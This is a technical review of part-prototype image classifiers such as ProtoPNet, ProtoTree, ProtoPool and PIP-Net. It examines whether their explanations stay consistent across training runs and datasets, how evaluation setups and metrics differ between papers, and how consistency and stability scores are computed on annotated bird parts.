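# Consistency of explanations in interpretable image models across datasets and training runs

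## How part-prototype models explain an image, and what can vary between runs

Part-prototype models are image classifiers that score each class by how strongly patches of an image match learned prototypes. A prototype represents a part, such as a bird's head or a car's tail light, and the user usually sees it as a patch of a training image. The matches produce the prediction and also serve as its explanation. Most work on these models uses photographs of birds and cars, but *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) also lists applications to X-rays, MRI scans, CT scans and mammograms.

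Papers on these models report explanation properties: how many prototypes a model uses, whether a prototype always marks the same part, and whether it lies on the object or the background. These figures come from a few runs. A run is one complete training of a model with a given seed (the number that fixes the random choices), data split and set of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). Another run may reach the same accuracy with different prototypes. Whether the reported properties also change depends on how the model computes its scores, which parts of training are random, and what each figure measures.

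Four datasets recur in this research. CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 images of 200 bird species, annotated with outlines, bounding boxes and body parts. Stanford Cars has 16,185 images of 196 car models. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) added 12,980 images of ten kinds of animal from NICO, split so that backgrounds differ between training and test. It also used Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has 37,322 images of 50 animal classes, to test how well models predict 49 visible attributes at once.

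### From image to class score

Most other part-prototype models descend from ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). ProtoPNet starts with a backbone, a neural network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The backbone and two small added layers turn a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors, each describing roughly one region of the image.

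Every prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid. The model measures the squared distance from prototype $p_j$ to each of the 49 grid vectors $\tilde{z}$, converts the distances into similarities, and keeps the largest:

$$s_j = \max_{\tilde{z}} \; \log \frac{\lVert \tilde{z} - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert \tilde{z} - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give similarities of about 0.7, 2.4 and 4.6, so the formula strongly favours near-exact matches. Only the best match in the image counts, because the model takes the maximum similarity (max pooling).

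A linear layer then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the products for each class. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker matches a head prototype of that species with similarity 6.499 and a wing prototype with 4.392, and both add to the woodpecker score. The model has ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species.

The software shows the user where a match lies by enlarging the 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the image and drawing a rectangle around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. Nauta and Seifert identify this step as the only part of the explanation that the design does not guarantee to be faithful, because the rectangle is an estimate of which pixels produced the scores that the model actually calculated.

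### Training, and where chance enters

ProtoPNet training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together to minimise

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}.$$

Cross-entropy penalises wrong classifications. The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of the image's class, averaged over the training images. The separation cost, Sep, is the negative of the same quantity for prototypes of other classes, so minimising it pushes those prototypes away from the image's patches. The last layer stays frozen throughout this stage, with a weight of 1 between each prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and every other class.

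Nearly all the randomness in training comes from the starting values of the prototypes and added layers, the order of the training images, and any random distortions applied to them. The losses do little to constrain the outcome, because they reward having some prototype of the right class near some patch, regardless of which part it represents. One run can place a sparrow's third prototype on the head and another can place it on the wing, with the same loss.

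The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest grid vector from a training image of its class, so the software can display the prototype as a real patch. Projection involves no randomness, but if two patches are almost equally close to the prototype, a tiny difference left over from the first stage determines which one the user sees. The choice also depends on the training set, since an image held out for validation cannot supply a patch.

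Chen and colleagues proved that projection cannot change a correct prediction if the prediction is confident enough and the prototypes move only a little. The score of the correct class falls by at most $\Delta = m' \log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, limits the movement. A wrong class can gain at most the same amount, so the prediction does not change if the top two scores are at least $2\Delta$ apart. With ten prototypes per class, $2\Delta$ is about 14 or more, a demanding margin compared with similarities of 4 to 6. The theorem covers only the predicted class, not which patch becomes a prototype's picture.

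In the third stage, the last layer is trained while the prototypes stay fixed. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights between prototypes and other classes drives those weights towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasoning of the form "not a wren, therefore a finch". The problem is convex, so in theory the lowest reachable loss does not depend on the starting weights. Schlinge and colleagues nevertheless started the cross-class weights at 0 instead of −0.5, because they could not otherwise reach the sparsity that the original work describes. This suggests that the optimisation can stop well short of its optimum. Random variation at this stage comes mainly from the prototypes learned in the earlier stages.

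Once training ends, the same image produces the same explanation every time, at least in principle.

### Three later designs

In ProtoPool, classes share prototypes. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, gave the bird model a pool of 202 prototypes and gave each class up to ten slots, filled from that pool. Random noise that starts strong and then fades helps determine which prototype fills each slot, so chance also affects which classes share a part.

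*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) treats each output channel of the backbone as a prototype and has no prototype vectors. After pretraining on pairs of randomly altered views that should activate the same channel, it makes the channels compete for every patch. Its last layer has no negative weights and few positive ones, whereas *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) describes the traditional ProtoPNet layer as dense, with every prototype slightly influencing every class.

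*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) describes ProtoTree, which places one prototype at each fork of a binary decision tree. The better the prototype matches the image, the more weight goes to the right-hand branch. On the bird images, a pruned tree kept about 202 prototypes, and a path from root to leaf passed about eight of them.

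### How large is an explanation?

Researchers usually measure the compactness of these models with four quantities. Let $w_{jc}$ be the weight from prototype $j$ to class $c$, and $s_j(x)$ the similarity of prototype $j$ to image $x$. The definitions below follow Schlinge and colleagues, who took the first three from the PIP-Net paper and added the fourth.

| Property | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
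| Global size | number of $j$ with $w_{jc} \neq 0$ for at least one $c$ | Prototypes the model uses in total |
| Local size | number of $j$ with $s_j(x) / \max_i s_i(x) > 0.1$ | Prototypes active for one image |
| Sparsity | share of all weights with $\lvert w_{jc} \rvert \le 0.001$ | How empty the last layer is |
| Negative-to-positive ratio | (number of $w_{jc} < -0.001$) / (number of $w_{jc} > 0.001$) | How far the model counts evidence against classes |

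For ProtoPool, whose last layer connects slots and not prototypes, they count global size from the table that assigns prototypes to slots.

Sparsity is easy to misread because it depends on the number of classes as well as the model's design. If every prototype of a ProtoPNet has a weight for its own class and none for the others, the sparsity is $1 - 1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This is 99.5% for 200 bird species and 90% for the ten animals of NICO. A bird model can therefore score above 99% while using all 2,000 of its prototypes.

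Local size can differ widely between runs that predict equally well. In an invented example, two runs of a model separate finches from wrens using ten prototypes per class, each with weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. For a photograph of a finch, run A gives one finch prototype a similarity of 4.0 and the other nineteen prototypes 0.2 each. The finch score is 4.0 + 9 × 0.2 = 5.8 and the wren score is 2.0. Run B gives all ten finch prototypes 1.0 and all ten wren prototypes 0.62, for scores of 10.0 and 6.2. The margin is 3.8 in both runs, so both assign the finch a probability of 97.8%. If the margins match on every test image, the runs have the same accuracy. The local size is 20 in run B but 1 in run A, because 0.2 is 5% of run A's maximum similarity.

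Because of the threshold, local size can also change a lot when the predicted probability changes little. If the weak similarities in run A rose from 0.2 to 0.41, its local size would also jump to 20, but the probability of a finch would fall only to 97.3%.

### Two meanings of consistency

"Consistency" has two senses in this literature. The broader one comes from the Co-12 framework in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), which reviewed 361 papers on explainable AI from 2014 to 2020 and sorted the qualities of a good explanation into twelve properties, all beginning with "Co". Six concern content: correctness (faithfulness to the model), completeness (how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers), consistency (whether identical inputs get identical explanations), continuity (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), contrastivity (whether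 the explanation distinguishes one outcome from another) and covariate complexity (how hard the explanation's features are to understand). Three concern presentation: compactness (size), composition (format) and confidence (information about certainty). The other three concern the user: context (relevance to the person's needs), coherence (agreement with prior knowledge) and controllability (scope for interaction).

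Consistency in this framework includes implementation invariance, the requirement that two models with the same outputs for all inputs should also have the same explanations. The review also cites a requirement that models with the same architecture but different seeds should give the same explanations when they follow the same reasoning path. That condition matters for part-prototype models because their explanation is their reasoning. If one run relies on heads and another on wings, each explanation may accurately describe its own model. The disagreement then shows that the training procedure does not determine the reasoning, and a user who takes "this species is recognisable by its wing" as a fact about the birds is relying on an explanation that describes only one run.

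In the narrower sense, consistency refers to the consistency score, which measures how reliably a prototype in one trained model matches the same annotated body part across images. Run-to-run consistency is the extent to which separately trained models give the same explanations, or explanations with the same properties. A high consistency score is not evidence of run-to-run consistency, because two runs can both score highly after learning entirely different parts. Two runs can also agree perfectly on prototypes that each match different parts in different images, such as the beak in one and the tail in another, so their scores are low.

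Few authors had tested consistency in the broader sense. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* lists one evaluation method for it and two papers that applied that method, compared with 39 papers that measured explanation size. A year later, Nauta and Seifert applied the framework to part-prototype models. They observed that most publications on explainable AI already reported accuracy over several runs, but they gave only two examples of publications that reported the consistency of explanations.

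For ProtoTree, Nauta and colleagues reported an average distance of 0.0020 between a prototype and its nearest training patch over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0068. The number of prototypes on the bird data was 201.6 ± 1.9. These figures show that each run produced a tree of similar size whose prototypes lay close to real patches, but not whether the patches were the same across runs.

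The other was ProtoPool. Rymarczyk and colleagues asked whether the similarity between two classes holds over many trainings. They answered with histograms from five runs on Stanford Cars, which show how many prototypes are shared by how many classes, and found negligible differences between runs. But the histograms don't show which classes share prototypes, so they would look the same if a sedan shared its prototypes with a coupe in one run and with a minivan in the next.

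The PIP-Net paper also checks consistency only partially. Nauta and colleagues reported a global size of 731 ± 19 on birds over three seeds for one backbone, but gave the local size, 12, without a spread. All three papers thus compare amounts across runs, and a stable amount is weaker evidence of consistent explanations than a stable set of parts.

### What can differ between two runs

A comparison of runs tests only what the experimenter allowed to change.

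| What changes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Seed | Whether starting values and other random draws decide which parts the model learns |
| Data order | Whether the sequence of training images matters, given the same starting values |
| Augmentation | Whether explanations depend on the random distortions drawn, or on the kinds of distortion allowed |
| Hardware and software | Whether the same code and seed reproduce the same model elsewhere |
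| Fold | Whether explanations depend on which images were in the training set |
| Hyperparameters | Whether a property belongs to the design or to one way of tuning it |
| Dataset | Whether a finding carries over to other objects and tasks |
| Metric code | Whether a figure reflects the model or the definition used to measure it |

One seed often controls the starting values, the data order and the augmentation, so changing it tests all three at once. Nauta and Seifert also list dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) and batch normalisation as sources of randomness, and note that careful code can remove most of this randomness but runs somewhat slower. A fixed seed then returns the same prototypes each time, but they may not be typical, since another seed may still return different ones.

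Cross-validation splits the training data into equal parts called folds, each of which serves once as validation data. Schlinge and colleagues used four folds, so each run trained on three, and any two runs shared two thirds of their training images. The variation across these runs combines the effect of the data with that of any randomness in training, and four runs give only a wide confidence interval for either.

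*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) shows that failing to separate these effects can lead to a wrong conclusion. It tracked how readily fine-tuned classifiers forget individual training images on two image datasets, CUB-200 and OCTDL. An earlier version compared runs with different splits row by row, even though the same row held different images in different runs. It found correlations near zero and concluded that forgetting was not reproducible. Matching the images by file path raised the two correlations on CUB-200 to 0.382 and 0.347, and holding the split fixed raised them further, to 0.444 and 0.366. The study concerns forgetting, not prototypes, but the same error could arise in any image-by-image comparison of explanations across folds.

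The effect of a change in training setup can also depend on the dataset. *ProtoMask* (2025), which builds prototypes using image segmentation, tested PIP-Net with and without cropping the images to the object. Without cropping, global size fell for natural objects, such as birds, and rose for manufactured ones, such as cars.

Metric code is the only source of variation in the table that can be tested without new training. Nauta and colleagues count a prototype towards PIP-Net's local size if it has a non-zero weight and its raw score exceeds 0.1. Schlinge and colleagues first divide each score by the largest one, and their formula covers all prototypes regardless of weight. Under a raw threshold of 0.1, run A in the finch example would have a local size of 20 instead of 1. The published local size for PIP-Net with a ResNet-50 backbone on birds rose from 12 in the original paper to 67.7 in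 the later evaluation, while ProtoPNet's fell from 2,000 to 1,348. The definitions cannot explain all of the differences, because the setups also differed. The original PIP-Net used a 28 × 28 grid and the later one a 7 × 7 grid. Applying both definitions to the same saved model would show how much of the gap comes from the code.

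## The original ProtoPNet protocol and the different setups that followed

Chen and colleagues trained and tested their model in a way that later work on part-prototype models partly kept and partly changed. They used the split supplied with CUB-200-2011, which puts about half of the images, or roughly 30 per species, in the training set and the rest in the test set. According to the instructions in the code package from Duke University, users should crop every photograph to the bird's bounding box before dividing the images, which removes most of the background from both sets.

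Chen and colleagues also augmented the data offline, saving randomly altered copies of the training images before training began. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) report in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that this produced 30 copies per image. If several runs use the same saved copies, the spread between their results excludes any variation that fresh alterations would have added.

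### What the original experiments measured

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with six backbones and reported the mean accuracy and standard deviation over three runs of each. On cropped bird images, the means ranged from 76.1% with VGG-16 to 80.2% with DenseNet-121, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same images were up to 3.5 points more accurate with four of the backbones and less accurate with the two VGG networks.

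For three backbones the paper also gives accuracy on full, uncropped images, without a spread.

| Backbone | Cropped images | Full images | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 78.0% ± 0.2 | 72.7% | 5.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% ± 0.2 | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% ± 0.3 | 75.7% | 4.4 |

Cropping therefore changed accuracy by more than ten times the standard deviation between runs. A small spread over three runs shows that accuracy is repeatable in one setup, but provides little evidence about accuracy in another.

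The highest accuracies came from combined networks, which add up the class scores of several ProtoPNets. Three networks together reached 84.8% on cropped bird images, and another three reached 80.8% on full images. Combining networks also makes the explanation longer, because three networks with 2,000 prototypes each give the user 6,000 to inspect.

Chen and colleagues chose the length of the feature vectors (128, 256 or 512) by what they call cross validation, but did not describe the folds. They did not measure any explanation property, so they reported no spread for one. They explicitly declined to quantify how interpretable individual units are. The paper shows examples of prototypes with their nearest image patches and says that these patches generally show the same concept, but it does not count how often this holds.

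### Test images in the training loop

In an appendix, Carmichael and colleagues, who built a variant called PixPNet, describe a problem in ProtoPNet's released code, which has no validation set. The training loop measures accuracy on the test set and, in epochs that include projection, saves the model before and after that step. Each saved model, or checkpoint, has its test accuracy in its file name, so the obvious choice for a user is the one with the highest test accuracy. Carmichael and colleagues state that test accuracy also influenced when training stopped, but the lines of code they reproduce do not contain an automatic stopping rule.

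Picking the best of several checkpoints in this way inflates the measured accuracy, because part of each score is luck. Suppose that ten checkpoints have the same true accuracy, and that for any two of them, exactly one is correct on 5% of the roughly 5,800 test images. The difference between their measured accuracies then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05/5800}$, or 0.29 points, which means about 0.21 points of independent noise per checkpoint. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected checkpoint's measured accuracy is on average about 0.3 points too high.

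In this invented example, the inflation is much smaller than the effect of cropping but as large as the spreads Chen and colleagues reported. The inflation grows if researchers also choose hyperparameters by test accuracy, since every configuration they try is another draw. Selection also makes runs look more alike than they are, because the best of ten draws varies about 0.59 times as much as a single draw.

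The same choice affects explanation properties, because each checkpoint has its own prototypes and weights. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of some property across ten checkpoints and $\rho$ its correlation with measured accuracy. If both the property and accuracy are normally distributed, picking the most accurate checkpoint shifts the expected value of the property by $1.54\,\rho\,\sigma$. For example, if global size had $\sigma = 20$ prototypes and $\rho = -0.5$, the selected model would be expected to have about 15 fewer prototypes than the average checkpoint.

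Selection on validation images can also cause such a shift. Selection on test images adds a further problem for properties measured on those same images, such as local size or whether a prototype lies on the bird. A checkpoint may rank first partly because its prototypes happen to match the right parts in these photographs, and both its accuracy and its explanation score would then tend to fall on new ones. Global size and sparsity depend only on the weights, so this second problem does not affect them, but they still describe a model that nobody could have picked without the test labels.

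The appendix does not estimate how large these effects are. Carmichael and colleagues reported that with the released code they came close to the original accuracies but could not reproduce them, and that others had the same difficulty. For PixPNet, they held out 10% of the training images for validation and averaged over ten trials. On uncropped bird images, its best version reached 81.8% accuracy, well above ProtoPNet's. But PixPNet also uses different backbones, a different distance measure and a simpler last layer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the test images.

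Later projects inherited the practice along with the code. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues state that they based its code on the original package, and their instructions use the same cropping and split. Carmichael and colleagues found no validation set in the code for ProtoPShare, ProtoTree, ProtoPool or several other descendants of ProtoPNet. Their survey does not include PIP-Net.

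A missing validation set is a bigger problem in some setups than in others. ProtoTree was trained for a fixed 100 epochs on birds and 500 on cars, which leaves less room for choosing a checkpoint that happens to score well on the test set, though its hyperparameters could still have been tuned on test images. ProtoPool was trained to convergence, with early stopping after 12 epochs, but its supplement omits the quantity used to decide when to stop. Schlinge and colleagues later retrained three models with a separate validation split.

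### What ProtoTree, ProtoPool and PIP-Net changed

The three later designs kept the bird and car datasets but changed much of the setup, including the pretraining. ProtoTree's bird model started from a backbone trained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, and so did ProtoPool's. For PIP-Net, Nauta and colleagues mention pretrained backbones but do not name the pretraining dataset in the main paper.

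| Bird experiments | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Cropped to the bird | Four corner crops plus the full image | Cropped to the bird | Cropping not stated in the main paper |
| Test images | Cropped | Full | Cropped | Cropping not stated in the main paper |
| Pretraining | ImageNet | iNaturalist | iNaturalist for ResNet-50, ImageNet for other backbones | Dataset not stated in the main paper |
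| Feature grid | 7 × 7 | 7 × 7 | 7 × 7 | 28 × 28 (ResNet-50) or 26 × 26 (ConvNeXt) |
| Runs | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Meaning of ± for accuracy | Standard deviation | Standard deviation | Standard error | Standard deviation |
| Explanation properties with a ± | None | Number of prototypes, distance to nearest patch, path length, fidelity | Classes per prototype (cars only) | Global size, purity |

Pretraining may matter about as much as cropping. ProtoPool reached 85.5% on birds with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, but only 81.5% with the deeper ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. ProtoTree's accuracy is 82.2% in its own paper, but Carmichael and colleagues list it at 73.2% with a DenseNet-121 in a comparison restricted to ImageNet pretraining. The backbones differ in both cases, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

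### What the reported spreads describe

In these papers, ± can mean the spread across runs, the spread across prototypes, or the uncertainty of a mean. Nauta and colleagues report the distance between a ProtoTree prototype and its nearest training patch on birds as 0.0020 ± 0.0068, and describe the ± as a standard deviation across five runs. But the standard deviation of five non-negative numbers can be at most $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.24, times their mean, and here it is 3.4 times the mean. The ± must therefore include differences between individual prototypes. It shows that a few prototypes lie much further from a real patch than most do, but not how much the average changes from one run to the next.

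The number of prototypes in a ProtoTree hardly varies between runs on either cars (195.4 ± 0.5) or birds. Much of this stability follows from the structure of the tree. A binary tree with $L$ leaves has $L - 1$ forks, each with one prototype. If about one leaf per class remains after pruning, the tree must have about 199 prototypes for 200 bird species and 195 for 196 car models. Trees with a maximum height of 8 had exactly 195 prototypes in all five runs on cars.

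Fidelity is more informative because each tree has only one value. It is the share of test images for which following a single path gives the same class as the whole weighted tree. On birds it was 0.999 ± 0.001 when the path led to the most probable leaf, so in every run the path used as the explanation almost always gave the same class as the full tree, whichever parts that run had learned.

For ProtoPool, Rymarczyk and colleagues reported that a prototype on Stanford Cars is shared by 2.73 ± 0.51 classes on average. The ± here probably refers to variation between runs rather than between prototypes, because every run had some prototypes shared by more than thirty classes, and even one of these among 195 would push the standard deviation across prototypes to almost 2. If so, the average varied by about 19% between runs, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the differences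 as negligible. The average also implies that a class used fewer than three different prototypes on average, although each class had up to ten slots.

The supplement to the ProtoPool paper comes closer to testing whether the same classes share parts from run to run. It includes a graph of five car classes, where each link shows the mean number of prototypes that two classes share over five runs. SUVs and sedans are linked, while a Rolls-Royce and a BMW share no prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues state that the graphs are consistent between runs, but they give no spread for any link, and five of the 196 classes are a small sample.

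PIP-Net offers the best evidence on explanation size, because training determines how many prototypes the model keeps. Nauta and colleagues set only an upper limit of 2,048 for ResNet-50 and 768 for ConvNeXt. On birds, the ResNet-50 models kept 731 ± 19 prototypes and the ConvNeXt models kept 495 ± 6. Across the three datasets, the standard deviation was between about 1% and 4% of the mean. Global size was fairly stable across seeds, and the choice of backbone changed it more than ten times as much as the seed did. No spread is reported for sparsity or local size. Prototype purity, which measures how often the ten best-matching patches show the same bird part, is reported with a spread (0.63 ± 0.25 with ResNet-50), but this describes variation between prototypes, not between seeds.

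Mixing standard errors with standard deviations also makes some models look steadier than others. According to its caption, PIP-Net's results table gives standard deviations, but it lists ProtoPool's accuracy as 85.5 ± 0.1, where 0.1 is a standard error. With five runs, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{5}$ times as large, or about 0.2. Conversely, ProtoPool's own table lists ProtoTree's standard deviation of 0.7 beside ProtoPool's standard errors.

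### Reasons for the differences, and what can be compared

Some changes were necessary for the new designs to work. Nauta and colleagues enlarged PIP-Net's grid because finer patches suit its training on pairs of altered views. ProtoTree adds one layer after the backbone instead of ProtoPNet's two, because with two layers its accuracy was lower and varied more across runs. Such changes are legitimate, but they mean that each published result measures a design together with its setup. Separating the two requires a further experiment, such as training PIP-Net on a 7 × 7 grid.

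With about 30 training images per bird species, a 10% validation split removes three images per class from training, which may explain the reluctance to use one. It does not justify using test images instead, since cross-validation lets every training image be used for both training and validation in turn. The datasets also differ in their annotations. Measuring purity requires labelled object parts, which CUB-200-2011 has, but the PIP-Net paper reports no purity for Stanford Cars.

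The amount of computation needed for training helps to explain the small number of runs. The recommended hardware for the original code package is four or eight GPUs. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) report in *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* that they chose batch sizes that let the model fit on one. Retraining every earlier model several times would require much more computation, so researchers copied accuracies from previous papers. However, a copied accuracy still depends on the cropping, pretraining and selection rule used in the paper it came from.

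The remaining reason, comparability with published numbers, is the only one that directly supports comparing results across papers, and only for the settings that researchers matched. Nauta and colleagues gave ProtoTree the same 7 × 7 grid as ProtoPNet for a fair comparison. But they compared ProtoTree's 82.2% with ProtoPNet's 79.2% even though ProtoTree had a larger backbone and pretraining on iNaturalist.

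ProtoPool and ProtoTree have the most similar setups. On birds, both use a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, the same input size, about 202 prototypes and five runs, and ProtoPool scores 3.3 points higher. But ProtoPool classified cropped test images, while ProtoTree classified full ones. Cropping added 4.4 to 5.8 points for ProtoPNet. It may help ProtoTree less, since ProtoTree trained on both crops and full images, but it could still account for much of ProtoPool's lead.

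Published explanation sizes are even harder to compare. In PIP-Net's table, the local size column gives the number of prototypes above a threshold for PIP-Net, the average path length for ProtoTree, and the total number of prototypes for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. Even ProtoPNet's global size differs between papers. ProtoTree's table lists 2,000 prototypes for the bird model with a ResNet-34 backbone, and ProtoPool's lists 1,655, probably because it counts them after pruning. Accuracy rankings have a similar weakness, and *This Looks Better than That* (2024) asks whether newer models' gains come from their methods or from better tuning.

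### CaBRNet and the limits of a fixed seed

*CaBRNet, An Open-Source Library For Developing And Evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models* (Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues, 2024) presents one response to these problems, a shared library that builds different part-prototype models from common components. Configuration files specify the backbone, data preparation, training schedule and method of drawing prototypes, and the library stores them with each trained model. Two papers using the library could still crop their images differently, but a reader could find the difference by comparing their configuration files.

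The library also stores the seed. Checkpoints saved partway through training include the state of every random number generator, so an interrupted run can continue exactly as it would have without the interruption. The stated aim is for the same parameters always to give the same results, but Xu-Darme and colleagues note that this holds only for a given combination of hardware and software, and the library did not yet record the hardware. The number of images processed at once during testing can also slightly alter the results, so the configuration files record it too.

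Version 0.2, from May 2024, supported ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with ProtoPool, ProtoPShare, TesNet and PIP-Net planned. It could load models trained with the original code of the two supported designs, so researchers could apply a new metric to an old model without retraining it. A compatibility mode reproduces the original calculations step by step to check that the rewritten code does the same thing.

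Storing the random seed lets another laboratory recover the same prototypes, but a hundred runs with that seed still amount to one sample from the training procedure. A stored seed also does not correct a biased procedure. If researchers use test accuracy to choose which checkpoint to keep, their choice is biased even when the pipeline is perfectly reproducible.

Using the same seed for two designs does not make them a matched pair either, because their data order and image augmentations can still differ. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree initialise different numbers of prototypes, so they draw different numbers of random values. This can change the later random draws unless the code gives each source of randomness its own generator.

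Xu-Darme and colleagues also planned to publish at least three trained models for each configuration and dataset, which would help researchers study run-to-run consistency more than the stored seeds do. They had already released six ProtoTrees trained on birds, with depths of 9 and 10. Anyone with the saved models can check whether two runs chose the same bird's wing as a prototype. Three models give only three pairs to compare, which is enough to reveal a large disagreement between runs but not to estimate how common such disagreement is.

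## Consistency and stability scores measured on bird parts

Anyone with a saved model can see what a prototype marks in different photographs, but they need a rule to decide whether the marks show the same part. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) based such a rule on the part annotations in CUB-200-2011 and used it to define the consistency score and a stability score, which measures how often a prototype stays on the same parts when noise is added to the image.

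### From a similarity map to a score

The calculation starts by centring a 72 × 72 pixel box on the highest value in the prototype's enlarged similarity map. The box takes up about 10% of a 224 × 224 image. The dataset marks fifteen body parts, such as the beak, the tail and each wing, with one point per part. A part counts as covered if its point lies inside the box, so a box on the head may cover several parts.

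For prototype $j$, let $o_{ij}(x)$ be 1 if the box on image $x$ contains part $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $u_i(x)$ be 1 if part $i$ is visible in that image. The coverage of part $i$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\sum_x o_{ij}(x)}{\sum_x u_i(x)},$$

where the sums run over all test images of the prototype's class, about 30 per bird species. A prototype is consistent if its best-covered part reaches 0.8. The consistency score is the share of the model's $M$ prototypes that pass:

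$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_i a_{ij} \ge 0.8\right]$$

The visibility rule, which Huang and colleagues describe in their supplement, matters for parts that come in pairs. A bird photographed from the side usually shows only one wing. A prototype that always marks the visible wing would cover the left wing in every image that shows it, but in only about half of all images.

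For the stability score, the researchers add Gaussian noise $\xi$ with a standard deviation of 0.2 and locate the box again. With $n_j$ test images in the prototype's class, the score is

$$S_{\text{sta}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_x \mathbf{1}\left[o_j(x) = o_j(x+\xi)\right].$$

Here $o_j(x)$ is the full list of fifteen zeros and ones. The two lists must match exactly, so a prototype that keeps the beak but loses an eye counts as unstable in that image. A box that contains no annotated part before or after the noise counts as stable, even if it lies on a branch.

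Prototypes that several classes share need a different set of images. For ProtoTree, Huang and colleagues used the 30 images that activate each prototype most strongly. For ProtoPool, they used images from the class with the strongest assignment to the prototype.

### One prototype in five images

Suppose a prototype belongs to a species with only five test images. The table shows three parts, and the box never contains any of the other twelve.

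| Image | Visible parts | Parts in the box | Parts in the box after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beak, left eye, tail | Beak, left eye | Beak, left eye |
| 2 | Beak, left eye, tail | Beak, left eye | Beak |
| 3 | Beak, tail | Beak | Beak |
| 4 | Beak, left eye, tail | Beak, left eye | Beak, left eye |
| 5 | Beak, left eye, tail | Tail | Tail |

Coverage is 4/5 = 0.8 for the beak, 3/4 = 0.75 for the left eye and 1/5 = 0.2 for the tail. The beak's coverage just reaches the threshold, so the prototype is consistent. Its stability is 4/5 = 0.8, because the noise changes the list only in image 2. Image 5 counts towards stability even though the prototype is on the tail instead of the beak.

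If the box had also missed the beak in image 4, beak coverage would have been 0.6 and the prototype would have added nothing to the consistency score. If the bird in image 5 had instead turned its head away, the denominator would have excluded that image and beak coverage would have risen to 4/4 = 1, even though the prototype would still have moved to the tail.

With 30 test images, a prototype passes with 24 hits and fails with 23. If many prototypes are close to this threshold, the score can change noticeably between runs even though each prototype behaves almost the same.

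### Scores by model and backbone

Huang and colleagues scored five existing designs on cropped bird images. Two of these are variants of ProtoPNet. TesNet gives each class its own subspace of features, and Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several pieces that can move relative to one another. Huang and colleagues also scored their own model, which adds a loss that keeps the final feature grid spatially aligned with the early layers. Each of its prototypes contributes only to its own class.

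Each cell gives consistency, then stability, in per cent.

| Model | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 / 21.6 | 16.4 / 23.2 | 17.6 / 19.8 | 21.5 / 24.4 | 18.8 / 28.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 / 53.8 | 28.3 / 56.7 | 31.6 / 60.4 | 24.9 / 58.9 | 21.2 / 58.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 / 57.6 | 35.7 / 58.4 | 36.2 / 62.7 | 48.5 / 55.3 | 40.6 / 61.2 |
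| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 / 57.0 | 44.2 / 53.5 | 40.6 / 61.5 | 61.4 / 64.7 | 46.7 / 63.9 |
| TesNet | 53.3 / 65.4 | 48.6 / 60.0 | 46.8 / 58.2 | 63.1 / 66.1 | 62.2 / 67.5 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.6 / 72.1 | 62.1 / 70.8 | 56.5 / 63.5 | 68.1 / 67.6 | 72.0 / 71.8 |

Fewer than a third of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed the consistency test on any backbone, which the hand-picked examples in earlier papers could not have shown. ProtoPNet's score ranged from 15.1 to 31.6 depending on the backbone. The backbone's effect also varied by model, with ProtoPNet scoring highest on VGG-19 and TesNet scoring lowest on it.

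Huang and colleagues report results for their own model as averages over four seeds, with no measure of spread. They do not say how many runs they used for the other models. ProtoPNet's accuracies in their table match those in the original paper to the decimal on VGG-19 and both DenseNets, so they were probably copied. If so, the accuracy and consistency in one row may come from different trained networks.

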